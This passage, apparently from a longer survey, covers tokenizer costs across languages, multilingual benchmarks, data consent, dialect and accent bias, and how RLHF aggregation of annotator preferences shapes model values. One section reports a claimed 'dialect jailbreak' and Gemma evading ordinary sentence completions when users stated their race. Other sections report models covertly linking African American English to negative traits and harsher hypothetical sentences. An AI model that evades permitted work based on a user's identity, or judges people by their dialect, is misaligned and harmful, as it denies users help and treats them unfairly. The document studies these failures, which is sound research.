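Companies usually charge developers by the token. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of language. The same service in Odia would cost about 5,000 rupees on Sarvam's largest model. These estimates don't account for the quality of the answers.

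Extra tokens also slow a model down, because it writes one token at a time, and they fill more of its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, calculates that a 128,000-token window on GPT-5 holds about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic words, so a long medical record might fit in English but not in Amharic. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, since one Amharic word can express what takes several in English. Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5 but 2.5 times as many on Google's Gemma 4. For N'Ko, a West African script, the ratio stays close to nine on all four tokenizers in Somide's cost comparison.

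People can sometimes reduce the number of tokens by typing in Latin letters, as many Hindi speakers do. This cut the count for Hindi by more than half with GPT-4's tokenizer. It makes little difference for most Indian languages with GPT-4o's, so speakers have one less reason to give up their own script.

Models also tend to give worse answers in languages whose text the tokenizer splits into more pieces. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a study that found this pattern across 16 African languages. But languages with poor tokenization usually also have little training text, so a better tokenizer alone might not improve the answers much. The same paper describes a method that chooses merges to favour whichever languages the tokenizer currently handles worst. Developers have to choose the tokenizer before pretraining, and replacing it in a finished model requires further work.

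### Apertus, a model built for wide coverage

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre lead the development of Apertus. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. According to the first version's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), about 40% of the training data was in languages other than English, compared with 8% for Llama 3.

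The developers use only openly available data and leave out material with restrictive licences. If a website's owner now asks automated programs to stay away, the developers also remove pages collected before the request. This gives some control to website owners, but not to people who commented on their sites. The developers publish the data, code and training methods, so outsiders can check which languages the data includes.

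Version 1.5, from October 2026, added images and speech and continued training with 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one. Among fully open models of its size, the smaller one leads on tests of knowledge and culture. In speech recognition, both models are strongest on long recordings and less common languages, while specialised systems remain better at English. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail models whose developers release the weights but not the data.

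A model can have a language in its training data and still be slow and expensive to use in that language, because its tokenizer splits the text into many more tokens. Arimbur and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Mistral-Nemo, a French model, uses 12.9 times as many tokens for Odia as for English. Apertus uses an adapted version of this tokenizer.

### How well current models work across languages

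The gap between English and other languages has become small on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page compares four Claude models' scores in other languages with their scores in English. In Yoruba, a Nigerian language, the best model reaches 98.5% of its English score and the weakest 87.0%. In Anthropic's previous table, the Yoruba figures ranged from 52.7% to 80.3%. The tests used professionally translated multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and medicine.

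In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models to separate gains in transfer between languages from gains in overall performance. They asked each question ten times in the original language and ten times in each translation, then estimated what share of a model's success in the original language carried over to the translations. This share rose from 90% in older models to 97% in newer ones on school mathematics, and from 75% to 93% on a broad exam. The newer models may have seen some of the questions in training, which would inflate these figures.

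Transfer did not clearly improve on a third test, which asks about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. On this test, about 79% of a model's success carried over to languages with the same script and 62% to languages with a different one. On the other two tests, the script made little difference. Reasoning skills seem to transfer between languages much more easily than facts do, which supports the idea that a group's own data matters most for local knowledge. A search tool can supply some of the missing facts if someone has put them online.

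Models still translate widely used languages much better than low-resource ones. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports tests in which models translated a text through several languages and back again. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 out of 100 on widely used languages and 79.4 on low-resource languages, where the next best model scored only 64.4. The gap is narrowing, however. In *M-GATE* (2026), another translation benchmark, average scores over successive models rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for widely used ones. The best recent models scored near 0.74 on low-resource languages.

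Long tasks are harder than single questions. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tasks on a simulated phone, such as finding emails and changing calendar entries. The table shows the share of tasks that selected agents completed at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% |
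| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 56.6% | 38.2% |

The ten languages included German, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese, all with far more text online than Yoruba. Allowing three attempts also makes the agents look better than they would to most users, who would try only once. On a single attempt, Claude's gap was 14 points instead of nine.

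Some of this gap comes from the test. Gemma 4 translated the tasks and sometimes changed their meaning. In Spanish, for instance, a request for events with certain "titles" became one about job titles. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of Claude's gap to the agent's mistakes, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to wrong grading. Developers have since released stronger models.

The researchers also conclude that larger models don't close the gap, since the difference between English and other languages grew from 8.1 points in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to 12.7 points in one with 397 billion. But English scores rose as well, and the average in other languages went from about 55% of the English score in the smaller model to about 60% in the larger one. Bajpai and colleagues warn against using the gap in points because it can widen while transfer improves.

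### Collecting new language data

Models can't learn local facts that nobody has recorded. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to collect more language data, with 60 partners including Google, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and the African research network Masakhane. The foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets a goal of enabling, within five years, 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages to use AI in their own language and voice. The partners plan to build open datasets and tests, and to turn the data into working products.

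Associated Press' *Gates Foundation aims to make AI accessible to more languages* (2026) repeats the foundation's example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken. A model could translate her words as saying she had "thrown away water", and a nurse might miss the urgency.

The coalition's statement is less clear about what would count as success. It doesn't list the languages, specify each partner's contribution or define how well a tool must work. A chatbot that handles greetings in a language but fails on medical questions could arguably count towards the 3.4 billion, so the promised tests will matter a great deal.

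The Indian Institute of Science runs Project Vaani with support from Google. The project aims to record about a million people across India's districts, which numbered 773 when it began. Speakers describe pictures in their own words instead of reading a script, so the recordings contain everyday speech. Because the project samples places rather than a fixed list of languages, it can also find ways of speaking that such a list would leave out. Speech recordings are especially useful for languages that people rarely write, though someone has to transcribe them before a text model can use them directly.

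Developers also make new text from existing material. Surangika Ranathunga, a computer scientist at Massey University in New Zealand, leads a team that searches the web for matching sentences in different languages and scans printed books. The university's *AI speaks English* reports that the team planned to release more than 100,000 matching sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English after three years of work. These sentences are valuable for translation, but they are a very small amount of text compared with the billions of tokens used in pretraining.

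Machine translation could produce far more text, but it can't add knowledge that the source lacks. A million American news articles translated into Sinhala would teach a model Sinhala grammar and American news. Ranathunga describes a generated mathematics problem in which someone takes Ceylon tea from Britain to Sri Lanka as a gift. The arithmetic may be correct, but the story makes no sense to a Sri Lankan child. Translation errors also enter the training data, and automatic checks may not remove them. Caciolai and colleagues cite research in which AI judges preferred machine back-translated text over human-written text in the same language. Synthetic text is safest when it teaches general skills and native speakers check samples.

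### Consent and ownership

Most people whose words are in web data never agreed to be included. The head of Mozilla Data Collective, a partner in the coalition, told the Associated Press that training on scraped language data was AI's "original sin". Projects that record volunteers can ask permission first, but permission is only useful if people understand what they are agreeing to. A farmer who records a folk tale for a speech dataset may not expect a foreign company to use their voice in a commercial product. If the farmer later withdraws, the project can delete the recording, but removing its influence from models already trained on it is much harder.

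Individual consent may also not settle who controls a language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from Māori speakers to build speech recognition. It holds them under a guardianship licence instead of releasing them publicly, because it wants the benefits to go to Māori people. Such a licence lets a community refuse a company's request, but it also requires independent researchers to ask for permission, and general-purpose models may improve more slowly in that language.

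The Gates coalition promises both open licences and data sovereignty, a community's or country's control over its data. The two can conflict because an open licence generally lets anyone use the data, including companies the community distrusts. A project could release ordinary conversation openly and keep ceremonial or family stories under local control. Communities would need to make that choice before publication, since nobody can reliably recall a dataset after others have copied it.

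### One shared model or many local ones

For a language with little text, a shared model has a large advantage. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model from scratch in one language with continuing to train an existing multilingual model. For models with 2 billion parameters, starting from the multilingual model was usually better below 144 billion training tokens, and starting from scratch was better above 283 billion. With only 5 billion tokens of text in a language, training would take almost 30 passes through that text to reach even the lower figure.

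The case for local models rests more on cost and control. Sarvam's tokenizer shows what a company can do when it designs for Indian languages from the start. Ranathunga wants countries to build and host their own systems, partly because people who use foreign services send their data abroad. A local developer can also fix an error in Sinhala without asking a company that supports hundreds of other languages, or risking worse results for speakers of those languages.

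A model that runs locally can still be inefficient, though. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needs about 4.5 times as many tokens as English on two downloadable models, Qwen2.5 and a version of Mistral. The extra tokens strain the memory of a cheap offline computer. On Sarvam-30B, the ratio is only 1.21. A school without reliable internet should check a model's tokenizer before choosing it.

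For most small languages, the best option is probably to adapt an open multilingual model such as Apertus. A local team can add its own text, keep the data local and benefit from what the model learned in other languages. Hindi and other languages with plenty of text can support models trained from scratch, if someone will pay for them. A team adapting a model to Odia might also have to replace the tokenizer. *The Invisible Language Tax* lists methods for moving a trained model to a new tokenizer, so the team might not have to repeat the pretraining.

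## Dialects and accents within one language

Two people who both write English can get different results from the same model if they use different dialects. Researchers have studied this most closely with African American English, which many Black Americans and some other people use. It has its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and speakers can leave out "is", as in "he at home". Researchers can write a message in both this dialect and standard American English, changing the form while keeping the meaning nearly the same. Both versions use the Latin alphabet, which rules out differences in script, one cause of the inequality between languages.

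### How much of the dialect reaches the training data

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining collections for African American English. They used a classifier trained on Twitter posts and counted the documents for which the dialect was the most likely label. The table shows some of the results.

| Collection | Share of documents labelled African American English |
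|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 before its word blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only highly educational pages. The shares of African American English in these datasets are all far below Black Americans' share of the US population. The comparison is rough, because not all Black Americans use the dialect, and those who do may write standard English online. The 0.12% of Dolma written in the dialect also amounts to about 3.1 million documents, so the quality of the text may matter as much as the quantity.

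When three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 texts, the classifier proved unreliable. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which it had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true shares may therefore be even lower than those in the table, although the classifier probably also missed some dialect passages in longer documents.

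Even among texts in the finished C4 that did contain dialect features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to have been written by a person. Others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect, such as "ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents that the classifier labelled as dialect overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how someone would ask a chatbot a practical question.

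The readers also judged 29% of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 25% stereotypical. These figures are much weaker evidence, because the readers' agreement was little better than chance on appropriateness and no better than chance on stereotyping.

### How filters treat the dialect

C4's blocklist removed 37% of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English, compared with about 8% of all documents. Dodge and colleagues found a similar figure for African American English, 42%. Leaving out "is" was the most common dialect feature before filtering but was much rarer afterwards, so the blocklist may have removed more text by some groups of speakers, such as Southerners, than by others.

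Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters that score text for language, toxicity or quality. They took pages labelled African American English from RedPajama-v2 and an equal number labelled White mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the African American English pages lower scores on average, so they are more likely to remove those pages. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, which contains very little of the dialect.

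This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the experiment didn't isolate the effect of dialect. It used pages to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 80%, and in that range readers had found dialect features in fewer than a third of the C4 texts. Some filters may have marked down lists of search terms rather than dialect. The two sets of pages also differed in subject and length.

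A second test avoided the labelling problem by using known sources. Most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of ordinary conversation in the dialect than to tweets or lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that a developer's choice of sources affects the dialect's representation more than the choice of filter does.

### What happens inside the model

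*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compares the dialect with standard English at every stage from the tokenizer to the final answer.

Across seven tokenizers, tweets in African American English needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than standard versions of the same tweets. This difference is very small compared with the one for Odia, which needs five times as many tokens as English on GPT-5. Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens than standard American English for the same text, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer.

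Yang gave eight models 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each in both versions. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% |
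| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% |

All eight models did worse on the dialect, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.5's three-point gap means about a third more mistakes (12.0% of problems instead of 8.9%). Speakers of the dialect would notice this most in long tasks, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

Part of the gap could come from the problems themselves. A rewritten problem might be slightly more ambiguous than the original, and a small change can alter the answer to a logic puzzle. Yang reports using a separate model to confirm that paired texts had similar meanings in two other datasets, but does not report this check for the reasoning problems.

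To test whether the tokenizer caused the gap, Yang had nine smaller models read the problems one character at a time. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, with no significant change overall, whereas it should have shrunk if poor word splitting were the cause. Yang could still identify a problem's dialect from the models' internal representations at least 86% of the time. This suggests that much of the difference lies in what the models have learned. But all nine had been trained with their normal tokenizers, so the test can't rule out an effect of tokenization during training.

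During pretraining, each document pushes a model's weights in a particular direction, called its gradient. Yang compared gradients using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, and found an average of 0.35 for two versions of the same problem, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English.

The comparison probably overstates how differently models treat the dialect, because gradients depend heavily on a text's form. Deleting 15% of the characters in a standard problem gave a similarity of 0.36, and typing it in alternating capitals gave 0.29. The unrelated problems also came from the same benchmark, so they probably shared much of their style and format.

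Models also predicted the dialect less well. Their average loss per token was 0.56 higher than on standard text, which means that they typically gave the correct next token about 1.75 times as much probability in standard text as in dialect text. One would expect this if the dialect were rare in their training data.

Yet unfamiliar text doesn't always lead to wrong answers. In the nine smaller models, misspelling, recapitalising or translating the standard problems lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while rewriting them in the dialect lowered it by 3.1. Either the models misunderstand something specific to the dialect, or the rewriting made some problems harder.

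**Post-training.** Yang gave ten reward models the same problem and answer in standard English and in the dialect. Eight scored the two versions differently, but the preferred version depended on the task. On average, they favoured standard English for programming and the dialect for logic and planning, though the effects were small. Two reward models built on different versions of the same Llama model had opposite preferences. Mire and colleagues (2025), cited in Haq and Saldías's *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), found a clearer result: reward models were on average 4% less accurate on text in the dialect.

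When the answer was a single word or fragment, the result was reversed, and the reward models gave higher scores to those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", than to those found only in the standard texts, such as "calculate". But the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and "calculate" is an odd answer regardless of dialect, so the scores may partly reflect how poorly such words fit the question.

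Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. The experiments can't establish this because they used only finished models. Scarce pretraining data alone might produce the higher loss, the different representations and the wrong answers. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of dialect text, then varying the post-training separately.

### What models infer about the speaker

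A model can interpret a message correctly and still rate its writer differently because of their dialect. Sociolinguists have studied this bias in people since the 1960s with the matched-guise technique. Participants hear the same person say the same thing in two accents or languages, usually without realising that it is one person, and rate the speaker's character each time. Any difference in the ratings reflects attitudes to the accent or language.

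In 2024 Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King adapted the technique for language models in *Nature*. They gave a model a sentence such as "A person who says [text] is", with the text in either African American or standard English, and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The association between the dialect and an adjective is:

association = average of log [P(adjective, after dialect text) ÷ P(adjective, after standard text)]

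If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect text and 1% after the standard text, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. A score of zero means no association. The method never mentions race, so it can detect prejudice that a model wouldn't express when asked directly about a racial group.

Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* reports that language models including GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, RoBERTa and T5 linked African American English to adjectives such as "dirty" and "lazy". These stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded in people. When the prompt named African Americans, the models' descriptions were much more positive. The models also tended to match speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them or sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback widened the gap between what models said about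 African Americans and how they judged the dialect. Kalluri, one of the researchers, compared companies' efforts to whack-a-mole because they fix only the problems that critics have already pointed out.

The original comparison did not show whether models react to race or to a dialect's low prestige. In 2026 Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which allows a comparison between a standard and a less prestigious variety from the same country. In the experiment, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), ten open models judged the writers of 260 sets of equivalent sentences as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The researchers measured the weight the models gave to words such as "reliable" and "shady", and found that models associated different dialects with different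 stereotypes.

In an interview with Smith (2026, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*), Abdullah explained that covert dialect bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so ordinary tests of its written output won't catch it. A biased probability may therefore not affect what a user sees. A landlord's program that uses a model to make yes-or-no decisions could turn a small difference in probability into a rejection, or it could give everyone the same answer. Before using such a program, a company should test its decisions on messages in its applicants' dialects.

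### Comparing people side by side

Many decisions involve comparing candidates instead of judging them one at a time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, using 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair contained a tweet in African American English and a standard English version written by a hired online worker. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

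The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's d:

d = average difference in ratings ÷ standard deviation of the differences

When the models rated each tweet separately, they generally gave the standard version higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. The effect size, d, was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness and below 0.2 for determination. Researchers usually consider a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

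The differences usually grew when a model compared both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. A recruiter who asks a model to rank ten cover letters may therefore get a more biased result than one who asks it to score each letter separately. But the finding needs checking on other models, because additional Llama models didn't consistently show this increase.

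These ratings also concern the tweets, not the people who wrote them. A worwho rewrites a tweet may make it clearer, so a higher articulateness score for the rewritten version isn't necessarily prejudice. That explanation is less convincing for traits such as intelligence and laziness.

### Dialect cues and stated identity

Naming a dialect can have a different effect from naming a racial group. In the side-by-side test, telling DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini which tweet was in which dialect increased their bias. But when the models rated tweets separately, the labels reduced bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that models associated speakers of dialects such as Bavarian with negative adjectives, and that labeling them as dialect speakers increased this bias more than writing in dialect did.

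This seems to contradict the 2024 finding that models described African Americans favourably when a prompt named them. The results may differ because developers have trained models to avoid insulting racial groups but have given less thought to people identified by their dialect. If so, a test that only names protected groups would miss bias triggered by the label "Bavarian speaker" or by the dialect itself.

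Haq and Saldías compared how models respond to users who state their identity and users who write in dialect. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others had no such statement but were written in African American or Singaporean English. Gemma failed to complete the sentence far more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user wrote in dialect. It usually evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, and rarely refused outright. Qwen never refused.

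Haq and Saldías describe this as a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets around a model's safety training. Their control weakens that interpretation, because Gemma also completed nearly all the requests in standard English that didn't mention identity. The main problem was the response to the user's stated race. The dialect requests were also artificial. One began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", a caricature of how most speakers would write to an assistant.

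Answers to users who wrote in dialect were slightly more negative than answers to users who stated their identity. This could mean that dialect users got less protection, or that the answers they got were less evasive. On a question about a politician's conviction, for instance, users who wrote in dialect learned that he had served time in prison, which was more useful than the vaguer answers given to users who said they were Black or Singaporean.

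### Accents in spoken conversations

Someone who writes standard English may still speak it with an accent that a model handles badly. Some voice products convert speech to text and pass the text to a language model, which receives any transcription errors but not the audio. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that the main speech-to-text systems get Black people's words wrong much more often than White people's. Companies use such systems to score job interviews, schools use them for reading tests, and doctors use them to write notes. A transcription error can therefore affect a decision even if the language model treats everyone's text equally.

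Other models process speech directly, without a separate transcript, so they also receive whatever the voice reveals about the speaker. Their accuracy on simple questions seems to depend little on accent. In one set of results from *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions was about 80% for American and British accents and 79% for Indian accents. Changing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, up to five percentage points.

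Open-ended replies vary more. *VIBE* (2026) tested models on recordings of people with different first languages speaking English. In a check with 24 speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates, so a developer who tested only hiring would have missed the task with the most bias. Models ranked similarly by accent bias on a second set of recordings (a correlation of 0.76), so the differences between them are probably not specific to one dataset.

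In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a study of six English accents, replies were rated equally respectful in 88% of comparisons. But one model, LFM2-Audio, gave less helpful answers to some speakers, and its helpfulness scores differed by 0.59 points between Southern British and Eastern European accents. Polite wording can make such unfairness hard to notice, since users rarely hear the answer someone else would have received.

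The evidence for a general accent penalty in that study is weak. Another AI model picked the worst reply in each of 238 groups. It chose the reply to the Eastern European accent 52 times and the reply to the Chinese accent 45 times, while chance alone would produce about 40 for each of the six accents. The overall differences weren't statistically significant. Accent bias in these models seems to depend on the task and the model, so a company should test the product it plans to use instead of relying on an average.

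### Attempts to reduce dialect bias

Counterfactual fine-tuning trains a model to give equivalent texts the same rating. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, using 80% of their tweet pairs for training. The target for both tweets in each pair was the score the model had originally given the standard version.

When the model rated tweets separately, the effect size fell for half of the 12 traits, including laziness and incoherence, and rose for others. The paper gives conflicting lists of the traits that improved, so the overall count is more trustworthy than any claim about a particular trait. In side-by-side comparisons, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The model had learned from separate ratings, and the correction didn't carry over to side-by-side comparisons, where the original bias was stronger.

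A developer could add side-by-side comparisons to the training data, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would work, or whether equal ratings for tweets would lead to equal treatment in hiring or housing. The researchers also tried prompting the model to be fair. This reduced bias in side-by-side comparisons and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied with the prompt's wording and between runs.

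Better data might address the reasoning gap as well as the stereotypes. Deas and colleagues recommend that speakers of the dialect help choose sources, and that developers include the dialect in the tests they use to compare datasets. If a test contains only standard English, a filter that removes every page in dialect will appear harmless. But collecting more text without the speakers' consent could threaten their privacy, and collecting it indiscriminately would add more lyrics and imitation advertisements. Recorded conversations from willing speakers would be much more useful per word, but they are expensive to collect and transcribe.

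### Should a model reply in the user's dialect?

Models usually answer in standard English, even when the user writes in another variety. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 across ten varieties of English (*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*). Native speakers also found problems such as stereotyping in the replies to non-standard varieties. One could see the switch to standard English as disrespectful, because it treats one group's way of writing as normal and everyone else's as something to correct.

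Many speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. People often keep a dialect for friends and family, and hearing it from a company's product can feel like mockery.

Current models may also write the dialect badly. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to produce interviews and tweets in the dialect, then compared the grammar with that of real speakers. In interviews, people used "ain't" 85 times per 10,000 sentences, while Gemma 2 used it 254 times and GPT-4o mini less than once. In tweets, people used "be" as in "he be driving" 44 times per 10,000 sentences, while Llama 3 used it four times.

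The models' content was often worse than their grammar. When asked to tell an African American person's life story, they repeatedly described absent fathers, gangs and an escape through basketball or the army. Some stories also expressed pride in Black history and in the dialect, but many closely resembled one another. The models were small or older, and newer ones may do better.

Understanding a dialect and writing in it are separate skills, and most users need only the first from a chatbot. A sensible default is for the chatbot to understand messages in any dialect, reply in clear standard English, and use the dialect only when asked. For a product in dialect, such as a game or an audiobook, the developer should pay native speakers to write or check the lines.

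## Whose judgements and opinions shape the model

The people who compare answers during post-training influence a chatbot's tone, its advice and the way it handles religion and politics, as well as its dialect. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one.

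### From comparisons to behaviour

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the secular reply, 30% prefer the religious one, and everyone is sure of their choice. The usual reward model gives each reply a score, r, and assumes that:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reproduce the annotators' choices. If 70% of annotators choose the secular reply and 30% choose the religious one, the secular reply must score ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, higher. The gap would be the same if every annotator slightly preferred the secular reply and picked it 70% of the time. The reward model therefore can't distinguish two groups with opposite views from one group that is a little unsure.

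The developer then adjusts the main model towards replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the ideal result is:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(β × r)

The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the scores count. The table shows what happens to a model that starts with an equal chance of giving either reply.

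| β | Secular reply | Religious reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% |

At β = 5, the 30% of people who want a religious reply would get one about once in 70 attempts.

The starting model matters too. If it gives the religious reply only 1% of the time, then even a 70% majority in favour of that reply would raise its share to just 2.3% at β = 1. If the starting probability is zero, no score can bring the reply back. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described here.)

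A group's influence depends on its share of the comparisons, so a few very active annotators can outweigh many occasional ones. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes this as unfairness in the procedure itself, because a minority loses even when its members all agree. It proposes learning a separate reward for each pattern of preferences, which narrowed the gap between groups in a controlled experiment. Many developers instead reduce each set of votes to its winner before training, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

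*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the scores of finished reward models with answers to opinion surveys and found that they match the opinions of some demographic groups better than others. Some models matched people's opinions more closely overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was consistent across models.

### When averaging defeats the majority

With more than two replies, the majority's favourite can also lose. Suppose a third, mixed reply offers general comfort and mentions faith only briefly. The 70% rank the replies secular, mixed, religious, and the 30% rank them mixed, religious, secular.

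*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that this kind of reward model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, given unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the scores. A reply's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The last column of the table adds a second religious reply, almost identical to the first.

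| Reply | Score with three replies | Score with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Secular | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mixed | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Religious | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The mixed reply now wins because everyone prefers it to the duplicate, although nobody's opinion has changed and 70% of people still prefer the secular reply. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are common in practice, since the candidate replies usually come from a language model that tends to repeat itself.

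The Borda count favours replies that few people dislike, so it can reward bland ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can erase a rare but important preference or dilute a strong one held by a large group.

### Asking more kinds of people

HH, an early public comparison dataset from Anthropic, relied on 115 annotators. Two later projects recruited far more people and recorded who they were. The figures in the table come from Zhang and colleagues.

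| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| People in demographically balanced subsets | None | 473 | 2,215 |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models, some of them about values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset covers 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

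The researchers used the ratings to test whether it matters who chooses the model. They let small samples of Americans pick a favourite from the 21 models and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller samples were more likely to make a poor choice, and samples of men tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Samples of 100 White participants chose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative samples of 100 did, but worse models for people who weren't White.

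American participants rated even the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. The models were from 2023, and people may like newer ones more, but better models would not remove disagreements about religion or abortion.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, found that recruiting more people can't make up for a narrow range of replies, because annotators can only choose from the replies they see. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Participants read everyday requests and chose between replies that leaned towards different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but in English, all 21 language models tested leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only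 41% of people's preferences.

Developers usually generate the candidate replies by running a model several times. Only 15% of sets of four made this way contained a reply with traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. The models could evidently write such replies but seldom did so by default.

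The researchers then tried to teach models each set of values. Training on ordinary candidate replies had almost no effect, even when the replies came from 21 different models. With the more varied candidates, the retrained model beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge chose the preferred replies and scored the results, so this shows that a model can learn the values from such data, but not that people would be happier with the retrained model.

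The team then collected a dataset, Community Alignment, using the varied candidate replies. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers measure disagreement about a single reply. The dataset covers only the five countries in the survey, so it has no annotators from Africa or East Asia.

### Correcting a skewed pool

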